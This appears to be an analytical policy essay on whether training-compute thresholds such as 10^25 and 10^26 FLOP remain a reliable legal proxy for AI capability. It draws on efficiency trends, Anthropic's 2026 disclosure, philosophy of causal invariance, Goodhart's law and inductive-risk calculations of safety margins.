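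Sixfold a year is an average, and the rate varies a good deal. If Davidson is right that many improvements help large runs most, a small developer gains less from them than a large one does. The pace of progress also appears to have changed over time. Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, picked out the 17 that had the highest index score when they were released, and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that, an acceleration of almost 90%.

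Epoch AI tested the result by redrawing the sample thousands of times. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. In 80 to 90% of the redrawn samples, depending on the criterion, two lines fitted better than one. The evidence for an acceleration is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Capability could have grown faster because of more compute as well as better methods, but the timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models.

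Epoch AI's April 2026 report found an acceleration in three of four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models jumped ahead when they appeared and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on that kind of task. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

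All three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Cyberattack is mostly programming, so the compute needed for a given cyberattack skill may be falling faster than the compute needed for a skill that is hard to check automatically. A legislature worried about several kinds of harm can't assume that the compute needed for each is falling at the same rate.

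### What the operation count undervalues

Developers have learned to get more capability from the same number of operations, and operations also differ in how much capability they add. In a 2025 essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy staff, Epoch AI describes how the total number of operations has become a poorer measure of what makes models capable. When lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, so a simple total was a reasonable measure.

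Reasoning training has weakened the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI probably built o1 by giving GPT-4o additional training that took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from letting o1 compute for longer before answering. Using the same amount of training compute for further pre-training would hardly have changed the scores. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition through reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

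A legal compute total counts an operation in pre-training the same as one in reasoning training. If one developer spends 2% of its compute on reasoning training and another spends 20%, their totals can be nearly the same even though their models differ widely in capability. The problem may fade if every developer ends up with a similar mix. In 2025 the mix was changing fast, because compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

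Other operations may never be counted. In distillation, a developer typically counts the compute used to train the small "student" model but not the large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and used about 3% of the compute. Developers also train on synthetic data, which other models write. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating that data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, an unusually high share. Europe's rules count this compute and President Biden's executive order did not, so the same model could have had two different legal totals. Neither counts the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

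The essay still defends compute as a way to choose which models to scrutinize, and predicts that the most capable models will keep coming from the developers that spend the most. It argues that changing the compute threshold would be enough if pre-training were only becoming more efficient, but not when developers add new kinds of training whose effects nobody can yet convert into a common unit.

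### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic gave the strongest evidence so far against a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. On 4 December its co-founder Kaplan wrote in the article on pre-training error that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote the same on X that day and discussed the consequences for regulation, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute figures.

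McCandlish confirmed on X that the total includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. The total therefore covers the later phases that California and New York count, and these models are still below the line. By those states' definitions, a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model", however capable it is.

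"Most" is imprecise, and Anthropic gave no figure for any single model. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26. Nesov earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 series used 3 × 10^26, but now considers about a quarter of that more likely. Part of the change corrects an earlier assumption that Anthropic used less precise, and therefore faster, arithmetic. An error that large in an outside estimate can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

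Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability in recent years to better algorithms. 机器之心 reports a bolder claim from the same article, that as AI makes research more productive, a developer could keep up with the frontier indefinitely without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need a great deal of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. On this account, a company's total computing power could remain a good guide to the strength of its models even after the size of a single training run no longer is.

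McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss strong models, and cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that had fallen outside the rules for this reason. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't be sure without knowing their figures. If it is right, Anthropic's models are stronger than their compute would suggest, compared with both older models and others from the same year.

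The disclosure rules out the assumption that a model has to exceed 10^26 to be among the most capable in the world. It doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering at Anthropic, because a company can train a small, a medium and a large model below 10^26 and find that the large one is best.

### Compute spent at use

Even a perfect count of training operations would not determine a model's capability, because users can let the model work for longer. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) token budgets ranging from small to very large and recorded how the success rate changed.

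On the institute's cybersecurity tasks, agents succeeded steadily more often as their token budget rose. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when agents could use at least 10 million tokens. In a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software engineering results by about 25%.

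The institute also estimated time horizons for cybersecurity, meaning the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which is a stricter standard than METR's. For the leading models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The institute had earlier found that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, developers would need about thirteen months to get the same sevenfold increase from better models.

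The extra computation is tiny compared with training. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so 50 million tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters take about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold. No statute could sensibly add this to the training total, because it varies with the task and the user.

Larger token budgets also widened the gap between newer and older models, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Some of the apparent growth in capability per unit of training compute therefore depends on how many tokens testers allow. But on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute found that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work,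 for instance by running a program.

AISI did not sort its models by training compute, so these results don't show whether the model with more training compute would still perform better at every budget. They do mean that a claim that one model is more capable than another is incomplete without a budget. A regulator who tests two models with different budgets, or with budgets too low for the stronger one, could conclude that training compute had failed as a guide to capability when the test was at fault.

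### Same recipe, same year, any year

The link between compute and capability could hold among models built with the same recipe, among rival models from the same year, or across years, meaning that a given amount of compute gives the same capability in any year. The results have different implications for each of these claims.

| Result | Same recipe | Same year | Any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 | Strong support | No test | No test |
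| Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 | Supports the ranking, but not a fixed gain | No test | No test |
| Pre-training error and AECI scores | Supports the second step when later training is similar | Against relying on error alone | Against |
| Epoch AI's compute estimates and time horizons | No test | Supports the ranking, with an important exception at the top | Against |
| Ho and colleagues on efficiency | No test | No test | Strongly against |
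| Anthropic's disclosure | No test | Suggests large differences between rivals | Strongly against |
| AISI on compute at use | Requires equal budgets | Requires equal budgets | Requires equal budgets |

The any-year claim, on which an absolute aim depends, fails without a correction. The sixfold estimate is a start, but a correction based on it would have to account for a change of pace in 2024 and for different rates for different skills. The same-year claim, which is enough for a relative aim, has held up better, but the evidence for it is already a year old. The comparison of rival models stops at the end of 2025, and until developers publish the compute of individual models from 2026, nobody outside the companies can repeat it for the models that regulators now have to classify.

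## Whether the link survives the rule itself

Most of the evidence linking compute to capability comes from years when no law imposed duties based on a model's operation count. A compute threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it, because they then have less to report and fewer rules to follow. A correlation that has held for decades can fail soon after someone gains a reason to disturb it. Woodward's theory of explanation separates generalizations that merely last from those that would still hold if someone changed the quantities in them.

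### Springs and barometers

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, builds the theory on the *intervention*, an idealized experiment. To learn whether a drug cures a disease, a doctor gives it to some patients and withholds it from others. The result means little if the treated patients were healthier to begin with, or if knowing they were getting the drug helped them recover. So a process that changes a quantity *X* counts as an intervention for testing *X*'s effect on *Y* only if it affects *Y* through *X* alone and is uncorrelated with *Y*'s other causes. A natural event that meets these conditions also counts.

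A generalization is *invariant* if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the quantities it mentions. Take a type of spring that obeys Hooke's law,

$$F = -k\,x,$$

where *x* is how far someone has stretched the spring, *F* is the force with which it pulls back, and *k* is a constant for springs of that type. Within a certain range, one can stretch the spring to a new length and the formula will give the new force. Beyond that range it fails, and the spring may break. It also fails if the spring gets very hot or somebody takes shears to it. Woodward thinks the formula still explains the spring's pull at ordinary lengths, though not very deeply, because it covers so few changes.

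By contrast, falling barometer readings and storms go together only because low air pressure causes both. To test whether the readings cause the storms, one could let a random number generator choose "high" or "low", move the needle there and nail it in place. This would not affect the weather, so the correlation would disappear. Because the correlation is not invariant under any intervention on the reading, it falls below Woodward's threshold for explaining anything. The statement about the coins in a pocket also falls below it, because dropping a coin in does not change what the coin is made of. Above the threshold, invariance comes in degrees, and the law of gravitation is far more invariant than the formula for the spring.

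Scaling experiments come close to interventions on compute, so the link is well above the threshold within a single training recipe. The link is less clear across companies. If the companies that buy the most compute also have the best researchers, some of the difference in capability between them and their rivals may come from the researchers rather than the compute. That part of the correlation is like the one between a barometer and the weather, and scaling experiments can't show how large it is.

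### A uniform sky

Woodward's case against Mitchell centers on the difference between lasting and being invariant. Every region of space contains faint radiation left over from the early universe, at a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. This generalization is about as stable as any in Mitchell's sense, since it holds almost everywhere. But if someone could warm the radiation in one region, the other regions would not change. The regions have the same temperature because they share a cause, so the temperature of one does not explain the temperature of the others.

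The reverse is also possible. A spring made in an unusual way from an unusual material might exist only in one small corner of the universe. The formula for its pull would have little stability, yet it could hold under many changes to the spring's length. Living things also provide cases where one property occurs without the other. The philosopher Kenneth Waters contrasts two facts about blood vessels. The first is that major arteries contain more elastin, a stretchy protein, than other vessels do. The second is that a vessel rich in elastin expands when it holds more fluid. The first fact may be true of a great many species and still give nobody a way to change anything.

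Mitchell has a fair reply, because she counts prediction among the uses of a law. An astronomer who wants to know the temperature of an unmeasured patch of sky should rely on the generalization about 2.7 degrees. Woodward's example shows that stability is not enough for explanation, but it does not undermine the value of stability for prediction.

For a lawmaker, the problem with stability is that it depends on whether the background conditions actually persist. Invariance depends instead on what would happen if somebody changed something, even if nobody ever does. The link between compute and capability may have lasted since 2010 partly because nobody gained anything by breaking it.

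### Resiliency

Mitchell and other philosophers have treated both notions as close relatives of a third, Brian Skyrms's *resiliency*. This one is about belief. Write Pr(*h*) for how strongly a person believes a statement *h*, and Pr(*h* | *e*) for how strongly the same person would believe it after learning *e*. The belief in *h* is resilient if

$$\Pr(h \mid e) \approx \Pr(h)$$

for every *e* in some chosen family of statements, each of them compatible both with *h* and with its denial. Skyrms and Karel Lambert hold that laws are generalizations in which belief is relatively resilient.

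Woodward's counterexample is the statement that no human beings live on other planets of the solar system. Most people would go on believing it even if many of their other beliefs changed, but a colony on Mars would make it false, and nobody considers it a law of nature. People can also lose confidence in a law that still holds. A physicist who learned that most experts in 2050 will reject general relativity would trust the theory less, but gravity would work as before.

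Skyrms's best example is the decay of uranium. Physicists have tried to change the chance that a uranium atom will decay, for instance by heating it, and have always failed. Woodward points out that this is a fact about what heat does to atoms. The example therefore illustrates invariance at least as well as firmness of belief.

The officials who run a compute threshold could believe in the link so firmly that one bad benchmark or one disappointing model would not change their minds, and after fifteen years of mostly confirming cases perhaps it shouldn't. Knowing how resilient their belief is helps them decide which news should prompt a review, such as Anthropic's December disclosure about training below 10^26 FLOP. But their confidence does not stop the link from weakening once a developer starts looking for a way around the threshold.

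### When the barometer is within reach

A harbourmaster can close the port whenever the barometer falls because falling readings go with storms, even if they don't cause them. For this purpose, the right question is whether the correlation is stable in Mitchell's sense. A rule that only sorts models could likewise rest on a correlation with no causal link behind it.

Now suppose that shipowners lose money whenever the port closes, and that one of them can get to the barometer. The harbourmaster's rule gives that owner a reason to keep the needle high, and once he does, ships will sail into storms. The harbourmaster relied on what Woodward calls a *passive* counterfactual, that if the reading were falling, a storm would follow. This is true as long as readings come about in the usual way. The corresponding *active* counterfactual, that the weather would follow the reading if somebody set it,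 is false.

### Goodhart and Lucas

Central bankers found this out in the 1970s. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that they wanted to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. Each country tended to target whichever measure of money had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 could explain some of the breakdown, but it seemed to be worst for the measures that governments had chosen as targets.

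Goodhart's law is that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put it more simply, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart drew the law from Britain's troubled experience with the monetary system it adopted in 1971. He presented it in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975, later reprinted as a chapter (Goodhart, 1984).

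Goodhart himself called his law a throwaway joke based on limited observation, and it deserves some suspicion. If bankers choose the measure with the best record, they are partly choosing the luckiest one, so it will tend to do worse afterwards even if nobody puts pressure on it. Lawmakers also chose compute for its good record, so some weakening of its link to capability would be unsurprising even without pressure from the rule. Some regularities also survive pressure very well. A weight limit on a bridge gives drivers a reason to lighten their lorries, but lighter lorries still put less strain on the bridge.

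Goodhart adds that authorities who set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. An AI regulator that measures its success by how few developers break the rules would face the same temptation.

The economist Robert Lucas made a deeper argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Governments were using statistical models of the economy to predict the effects of new policies. The equations in these models describe how people behave, which depends partly on the policies they expect. If a government changes its policy, people will change their behavior, and the old equations will no longer describe it.

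Lucas's main example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Sellers see the price of their own product rise and can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up. They assume a bit of both and produce somewhat more. In a simple version of the model,

$$y_t = y^{*}_t + b\,(\Delta p_t - \pi).$$

Here *y* is output and *y*\* is its normal level (both as logarithms), Δ*p* is actual inflation, π is the inflation that sellers expect, and *b* is a positive constant. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so sellers expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output will be about 1% above normal. An economist who plots output against inflation for those years will find a reliable trade-off and may advise the government to raise inflation to 6% permanently. At first output will be 2% above normal, but once sellers expect 6%, Δ*p* − π will be zero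 and output will return to normal.

The economist in this story fitted the old data correctly, but that was no protection against a change of policy. Lucas accepts that the models of the day made good short-term forecasts, helped by forecasters who kept adjusting the constants, but denies that this success was any evidence about the effects of a new policy. People can also respond quickly. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people will spend about as much as before from a smaller take-home pay, so the share they spend will jump at once. A developer knows its operation count before training starts and could respond just as quickly to a compute rule.

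Lucas's argument applies only partly to AI. Training does not respond to expectations about policy, so a given recipe and amount of compute will produce the same kind of model whatever the law says. But the law can change which recipes developers choose and how much compute they buy. Lucas's argument therefore casts doubt on the correlation between compute and capability across rival developers' models, on which a threshold rests, but not on scaling laws for a fixed recipe.

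### What the link has to survive

A regularity can support a rule only if it still holds after people respond to the rule. It need not be a law of nature, but having held in the past is not enough. Woodward notes that each science has its own view of which changes matter. Microeconomists want their principles to hold when prices or information change, but they don't mind that brain surgery could make a selfish person generous. For a regulator, the changes that matter most are the ones that would save a developer money or trouble under the rule.

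An example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, which Woodward quotes, shows how a real causal link can fail this condition. On a flat, dry road, the position of a car's accelerator pedal determines its top speed very accurately. The relationship is invariant, since pressing the pedal further makes the car go faster, but it is also fragile, because a hill, a headwind or a set of clean spark plugs will change it. If a legislature worried about speeding made it illegal to press the pedal beyond a certain point, some drivers would slow down, but others would tune their engines to go faster within the legal limit on the pedal.

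Developers have the same two options. Alder, the imaginary developer, used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train its larger 2026 model, which scored 62. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP and is meant to cover every model scoring 60 or more. If Alder cuts the run to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the score drops by about 3.5 points to 58.5, and the rule rightly no longer covers the model, because lawmakers didn't intend to regulate models that score below 60. But if Alder also finds a better recipe that adds 3.5 points, the smaller run will still produce a model that scores 62, and the rule won't cover it.

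If developers respond to the rule by using less compute and losing some capability, compute remains a usable proxy, and a legislature might even welcome that response. The proxy fails if they reduce the compute that the rule counts while keeping the capability, much as carmakers defeated emissions tests with diesel engines that ran cleanly only in the laboratory.

Woodward's conditions explain why the two responses differ so much. Training with the same recipe for less time is an intervention on compute, but training for less time with a better recipe is not, because it changes another cause of capability. Similarly, a small stretch breaks Hooke's law if it bends the spring's metal out of shape, but not if it is done gently. So the threshold could fail even if the effect of compute on capability were perfectly invariant under interventions. The regulator also needs the rest of the recipe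 to stay fixed, or to change in much the same way for everyone.

The causal link still makes the rule harder to avoid, because developers who cut compute have to make up the lost capability some other way. If compute had no effect on capability, they could cut it without making their models less capable.

Developers can replace compute that the rule counts by using a more efficient method, drawing on the training of another model, or shifting work to a stage that the rule doesn't count. They already do all three for reasons unrelated to the law. Substitution prompted by the rule would do more damage for its size, because it would be concentrated among the models just above the threshold instead of spread across the industry.

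### Splitting up a training run

Another worry is that developers might hide their compute. American officials had proposed that data centers verify the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a very large model. In a late 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Dean Ball objected that developers could avoid this check through decentralized training. A developer would spread one training run over several data centers, so that no single data center would supply enough computing power to trigger the check.

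Splitting a training run across data centers would be hard, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to billions of parameters and the speed of light in optical fiber limits how fast they can do it. Hyperdimensional acknowledges that nobody knew whether one run could span data centers that belong to different companies or contain different types of chip, and Ball was not very worried that the leading American companies would hide anything. But almost everyone in AI has a reason other than concealment to want the technique. Large companies could draw power from several regional grids, universities could pool their few hundred chips each, and Chinese developers, who are short of chips because of US export controls, could make better use of the ones they have.

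Decentralized training does not change the link between compute and capability. If a developer spreads a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP over ten sites, the total is the same, the model is as capable as that recipe makes it, and the laws in Europe, California and New York apply to the total. But outsiders would find it harder to check that total, and being able to check it is one of the main reasons for basing regulation on compute. A regulator would have to rely more on the developer's own figures or combine records from many data centers. This is a serious enforcement problem that a better theory of scaling would not solve.

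### Have developers responded?

There is little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 on whether any developer has changed its training because of a threshold. The most relevant evidence is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models fall below California's threshold. In IT之家's report of the disclosure, Sam McCandlish did not mention avoiding the rule. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the Californian bill, and it has since asked for a lower threshold of 10^25. It would be unlikely to ask for this if it had shrunk its training runs to escape the law. But the request doesn't show what other developers have done, and supporting a stricter law is much easier than obeying one.

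If thresholds were changing developers' behavior, one would expect training runs to cluster just below them. Epoch AI's compute estimates for eight models from 2025 show no such cluster. None lies between 5 × 10^24 and the European threshold of 10^25, or between 7 × 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26. By these estimates, five of the eight used between a third and a half of the compute that would trigger the European rule, which could be a sign of avoidance. But four of those five are Chinese, including three versions of DeepSeek's models, and a shortage of chips explains a modest training run at least as well as European law does. Eight models are also far too few for this test, and an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two can't show which side of a threshold a developer was aiming for.

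Better evidence will be hard to get, because publishing compute figures puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage, as McCandlish conceded in Anthropic's case. Even with the figures, an outsider could rarely tell whether a developer made a model efficient to avoid a rule or to save money. California's law and European enforcement also began only in 2026, so developers planned many of that year's models before then. The lack of visible avoidance so far is therefore weak evidence that there will be none.

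### What expensive compute prevents

The high cost of compute is the best reason to expect little avoidance. Hyperdimensional describes compute as a major expense that developers learn to use more efficiently over time. A developer that could get the same model from half the operations would almost certainly do so even without regulation.

Suppose that a new method would save a developer *s* dollars of compute and bring its model below the threshold, that the method would cost *k* dollars to develop, and that escaping the legal duties is worth *b* dollars. Without a rule, the developer adopts the method if *k* is less than *s*. With the rule, it does so if *k* is less than *s* + *b*. The rule therefore changes the decision only when

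$$s < k < s + b.$$

At the prices that Heim and Koessler used, cutting compute from 2 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP would save a developer about $70 million. If the rule's duties cost the developer $5 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the rule would change its decision only about methods that make this cut for between $70 million and $75 million. The developer would adopt cheaper methods even without the rule and reject more expensive ones even with it.

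Competition narrows the gap further. In the test-score example, Alder used a recipe worth 3.5 points to stay at 62 with less compute. With the same recipe and the full 2 × 10^26 FLOP, its model would have scored 65.5. A company that wants the best model on the market therefore has a reason not to stay below the threshold, since it would give up those points and its rivals might not.

The argument gets weaker as the duties get heavier, because *b* is the width of the gap. Heim and Koessler advise attaching only light duties to a crude proxy, and the inequality adds a reason to do so, since heavy duties make the proxy cruder. Europe is more exposed to this problem than California. Going from 2 × 10^25 FLOP to 10^25 would save only about $7 million at the same prices, while the European duties include evaluating the model and mitigating its risks. Developers whose runs are many times larger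 than the threshold have little to gain from getting below it, because they would have to give up too much capability. The temptation is greatest for a company whose next model would be slightly over the threshold.

The high price of compute also protects the proxy only if the law counts the same operations that a developer pays for. A developer that moves work from a counted stage of training to an uncounted one may save no compute. In that case *s* is zero, and the developer gains from the move whenever it costs less than complying with the duties.

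## Reliability within a stated domain and period

Lawmakers can't stop developers from finding better methods, or from looking for ways round a compute threshold. They can decide in advance how much error they will accept, for how long, and what would make them change the number. Under the bounded-reliability standard, a legislature may rely on the link between compute and capability if it can answer six questions and the evidence supports its answers:

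1. Purpose: which models should the rule catch, and what must their developers then do?
2. Domain: for which kinds of model, and which developers, does the link have to hold?
3. Period: how long does it have to hold before somebody can change the threshold?
4. Errors: what share of the models it should catch may the rule miss, and what share of the others may it cover needlessly?
5. Signs of failure: which observations would show that the link no longer holds well enough?
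6. Alternatives: would anything else sort the same models better at an acceptable price?

The compute statutes contain no figure that answers the fourth question, though error rates are easy to define. In the invented example of Alder and Birch, the threshold missed one of the three models it should have covered and needlessly covered one of the other three, so both error rates were one third. The lower threshold would have reduced the first rate to zero without changing the second.

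A lower compute threshold usually covers more weak models as well as more strong ones, so lawmakers have to decide how many weak models they would accept covering to avoid missing a strong one.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Philosophers of science discuss this kind of choice in terms of *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

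The same reasoning gives a rule for covering AI models. Let *p* be the probability that a model is one the rule should catch, *M* the average cost of missing such a model, and *N* the cost of covering a model needlessly. Covering the model is worthwhile if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*N*, which means

$$p > \frac{N}{M+N}.$$

Suppose the duties cost a developer $5 million and lower a dangerous model's chance of causing a $1 billion accident by five percentage points. Then *M* is $50 million, and the rule should cover any model with more than about a 9% chance of being dangerous. Covering ten harmless models for each dangerous one would be acceptable.

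*M* is only the harm that the duties would have prevented. If lawmakers replace the duties with a form that costs $500,000 to complete and lowers the chance of an accident by half a percentage point, *N* and *M* both fall to a tenth of their previous values and the answer is still 9%. Lighter duties justify a lower threshold only if they keep a larger share of the original duties' benefit than of their cost. A short test that finds most dangerous models could easily meet that condition, while a form that nobody reads would not.

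The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This division of labour is attractive for compute thresholds, since researchers could estimate the error rates and the legislature could decide which rates to tolerate.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) shows why the division can't be complete. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 to find out whether dioxin causes cancer, and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, so the pathologists had to decide how to classify them before there was any probability to report. Counting the doubtful ones as cancer makes a false alarm more likely, and leaving them out makes a missed danger more likely.

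Uncertainty about training compute can make a compute threshold's errors hard to count. The plausible range for GPT-5, for example, extends to both sides of 10^26 FLOP. An analyst who uses the best estimate, which is below 10^26, will record GPT-5 as a model that a 10^26 threshold missed, while one who assumes it crossed the threshold won't. Because there are so few leading models, that one decision could noticeably change the error rate, so researchers should state how they classified borderline cases.

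### How long a safety margin lasts

For a rule with an absolute aim, the period is the hardest part of the standard to meet. Suppose a developer of average efficiency now needs *D* FLOP to train a model with some dangerous skill. Lawmakers leave a safety margin by setting the threshold at *D*/*m*. If efficiency grows *g*-fold a year, the skill will take only *D*/*gᵗ* after *t* years. The rule can start to miss dangerous models once that figure falls below the threshold, which happens after

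$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

A developer that is *e* times as efficient as the average reaches that point sooner, after ln(*m*/*e*)/ln(*g*) years. The table gives the results for the sixfold yearly growth that Ho and colleagues estimated, and for a rate half as high.

| Margin (*m*) | Years at *g* = 3 | Years at *g* = 6 | Years at *g* = 6, for a developer three times as efficient |
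|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Suppose that in December 2026 an average developer needed 10^26 FLOP to train a model with the dangerous skill, and the threshold was 10^25. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, that developer could train such a model below the threshold from March 2028, and a developer three times as efficient could do so from August 2027. The earlier date matters more, because a rule meant to cover every dangerous model has to cover those trained by the most efficient developer.

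Making the margin ten times larger always adds the same amount of time, about 1.3 years if growth is sixfold a year. But the regulation then needlessly covers every model between the threshold and the danger level from the first day. Overestimating *D* also uses up time. If the skill takes a third of the compute that lawmakers assumed, they lose about seven months, whatever the size of the margin.

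One can also calculate the margin from the time lawmakers need. Suppose an agency reviews the threshold once a year and the legislature takes another year to act. The threshold then has to last two years, so the margin for a developer three times as efficient as average has to be 3 × 6², or 108, and a tenfold margin would be far too small.

International agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters have the same weakness. After Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute, backslashN pointed out that one such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit them. That assumption becomes harder to meet as efficiency grows, because developers can then exploit the algorithms on smaller clusters.

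A threshold with an absolute aim has a limited useful life, even if lawmakers lower it every year to keep pace perfectly. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the same capability would take 1/216 of the compute after three years, which would cost about $320,000 even if chips got no cheaper. A threshold below that level would cover universities and small start-ups, which the original threshold excluded.

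### When the threshold should rise

Lawmakers who want to cover only the leading models have the opposite problem, because a fixed threshold covers models that are further and further behind the leaders. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If a rule is meant to cover only ten or twenty leaders, most of those models would be covered needlessly.

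Suppose two legislatures start with the same compute threshold. One has a relative aim and raises its threshold fourfold a year, in line with growth in the compute used for notable training runs since 2010. The other has an absolute aim and cuts its threshold sixfold a year. After two years, the first threshold has risen 16-fold and the second has fallen 36-fold, so the first is 576 times the second.

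A threshold meant to cover the leading models could be a fixed fraction of the largest known training run, which would make the yearly updates automatic. The fraction has to allow for differences in efficiency among those models. In 2025, GPT-5 slightly outperformed Grok 4, the model with the largest estimated run, on about an eighth of the compute. A threshold at half of the largest run would have missed GPT-5, while one at a tenth, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would have covered both models and left out the weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

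Lawmakers shouldn't raise the compute threshold out of habit. If leading developers are getting better results without larger training runs, as Kaplan reports of Anthropic, a threshold that rises fourfold a year will soon exceed the compute used to train the models it should cover.

### The dispute over 10^25

In late 2026 American policymakers were arguing about a specific threshold for regulating AI developers. Anthropic (2026) had proposed in June, in its *Advanced AI Framework*, that federal rules should cover any developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish risk reports at least every six months, keep their models secure and regularly engage an independent evaluator.

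A draft federal bill based on these proposals leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP was too low. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Anthropic's chief executive repeated the call for legislation in November, with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development among its elements (Amodei, 2026,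 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Sacks answered on 30 November that 10^25 is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Much of this disagreement is about purpose. Sacks has the relative aim of covering the companies at the frontier, while Anthropic has the absolute aim of covering models "when they have strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks". Whether a threshold serves Anthropic's aim depends on how far it is from the least compute needed to build a dangerous model, and hardly at all on how far it is from the largest training run.

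That second distance is probably much less than a hundredfold. If one of the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP already had a dangerous skill, the margin for a developer as efficient as Anthropic would be less than ten, and at sixfold annual growth it would last less than 1.3 years. backslashN quotes Anthropic as adding that many of its models used "considerably less". If the model had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the margin would last about seven months. For an absolute aim, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore looks barely low enough, and 10^26 is already too high.

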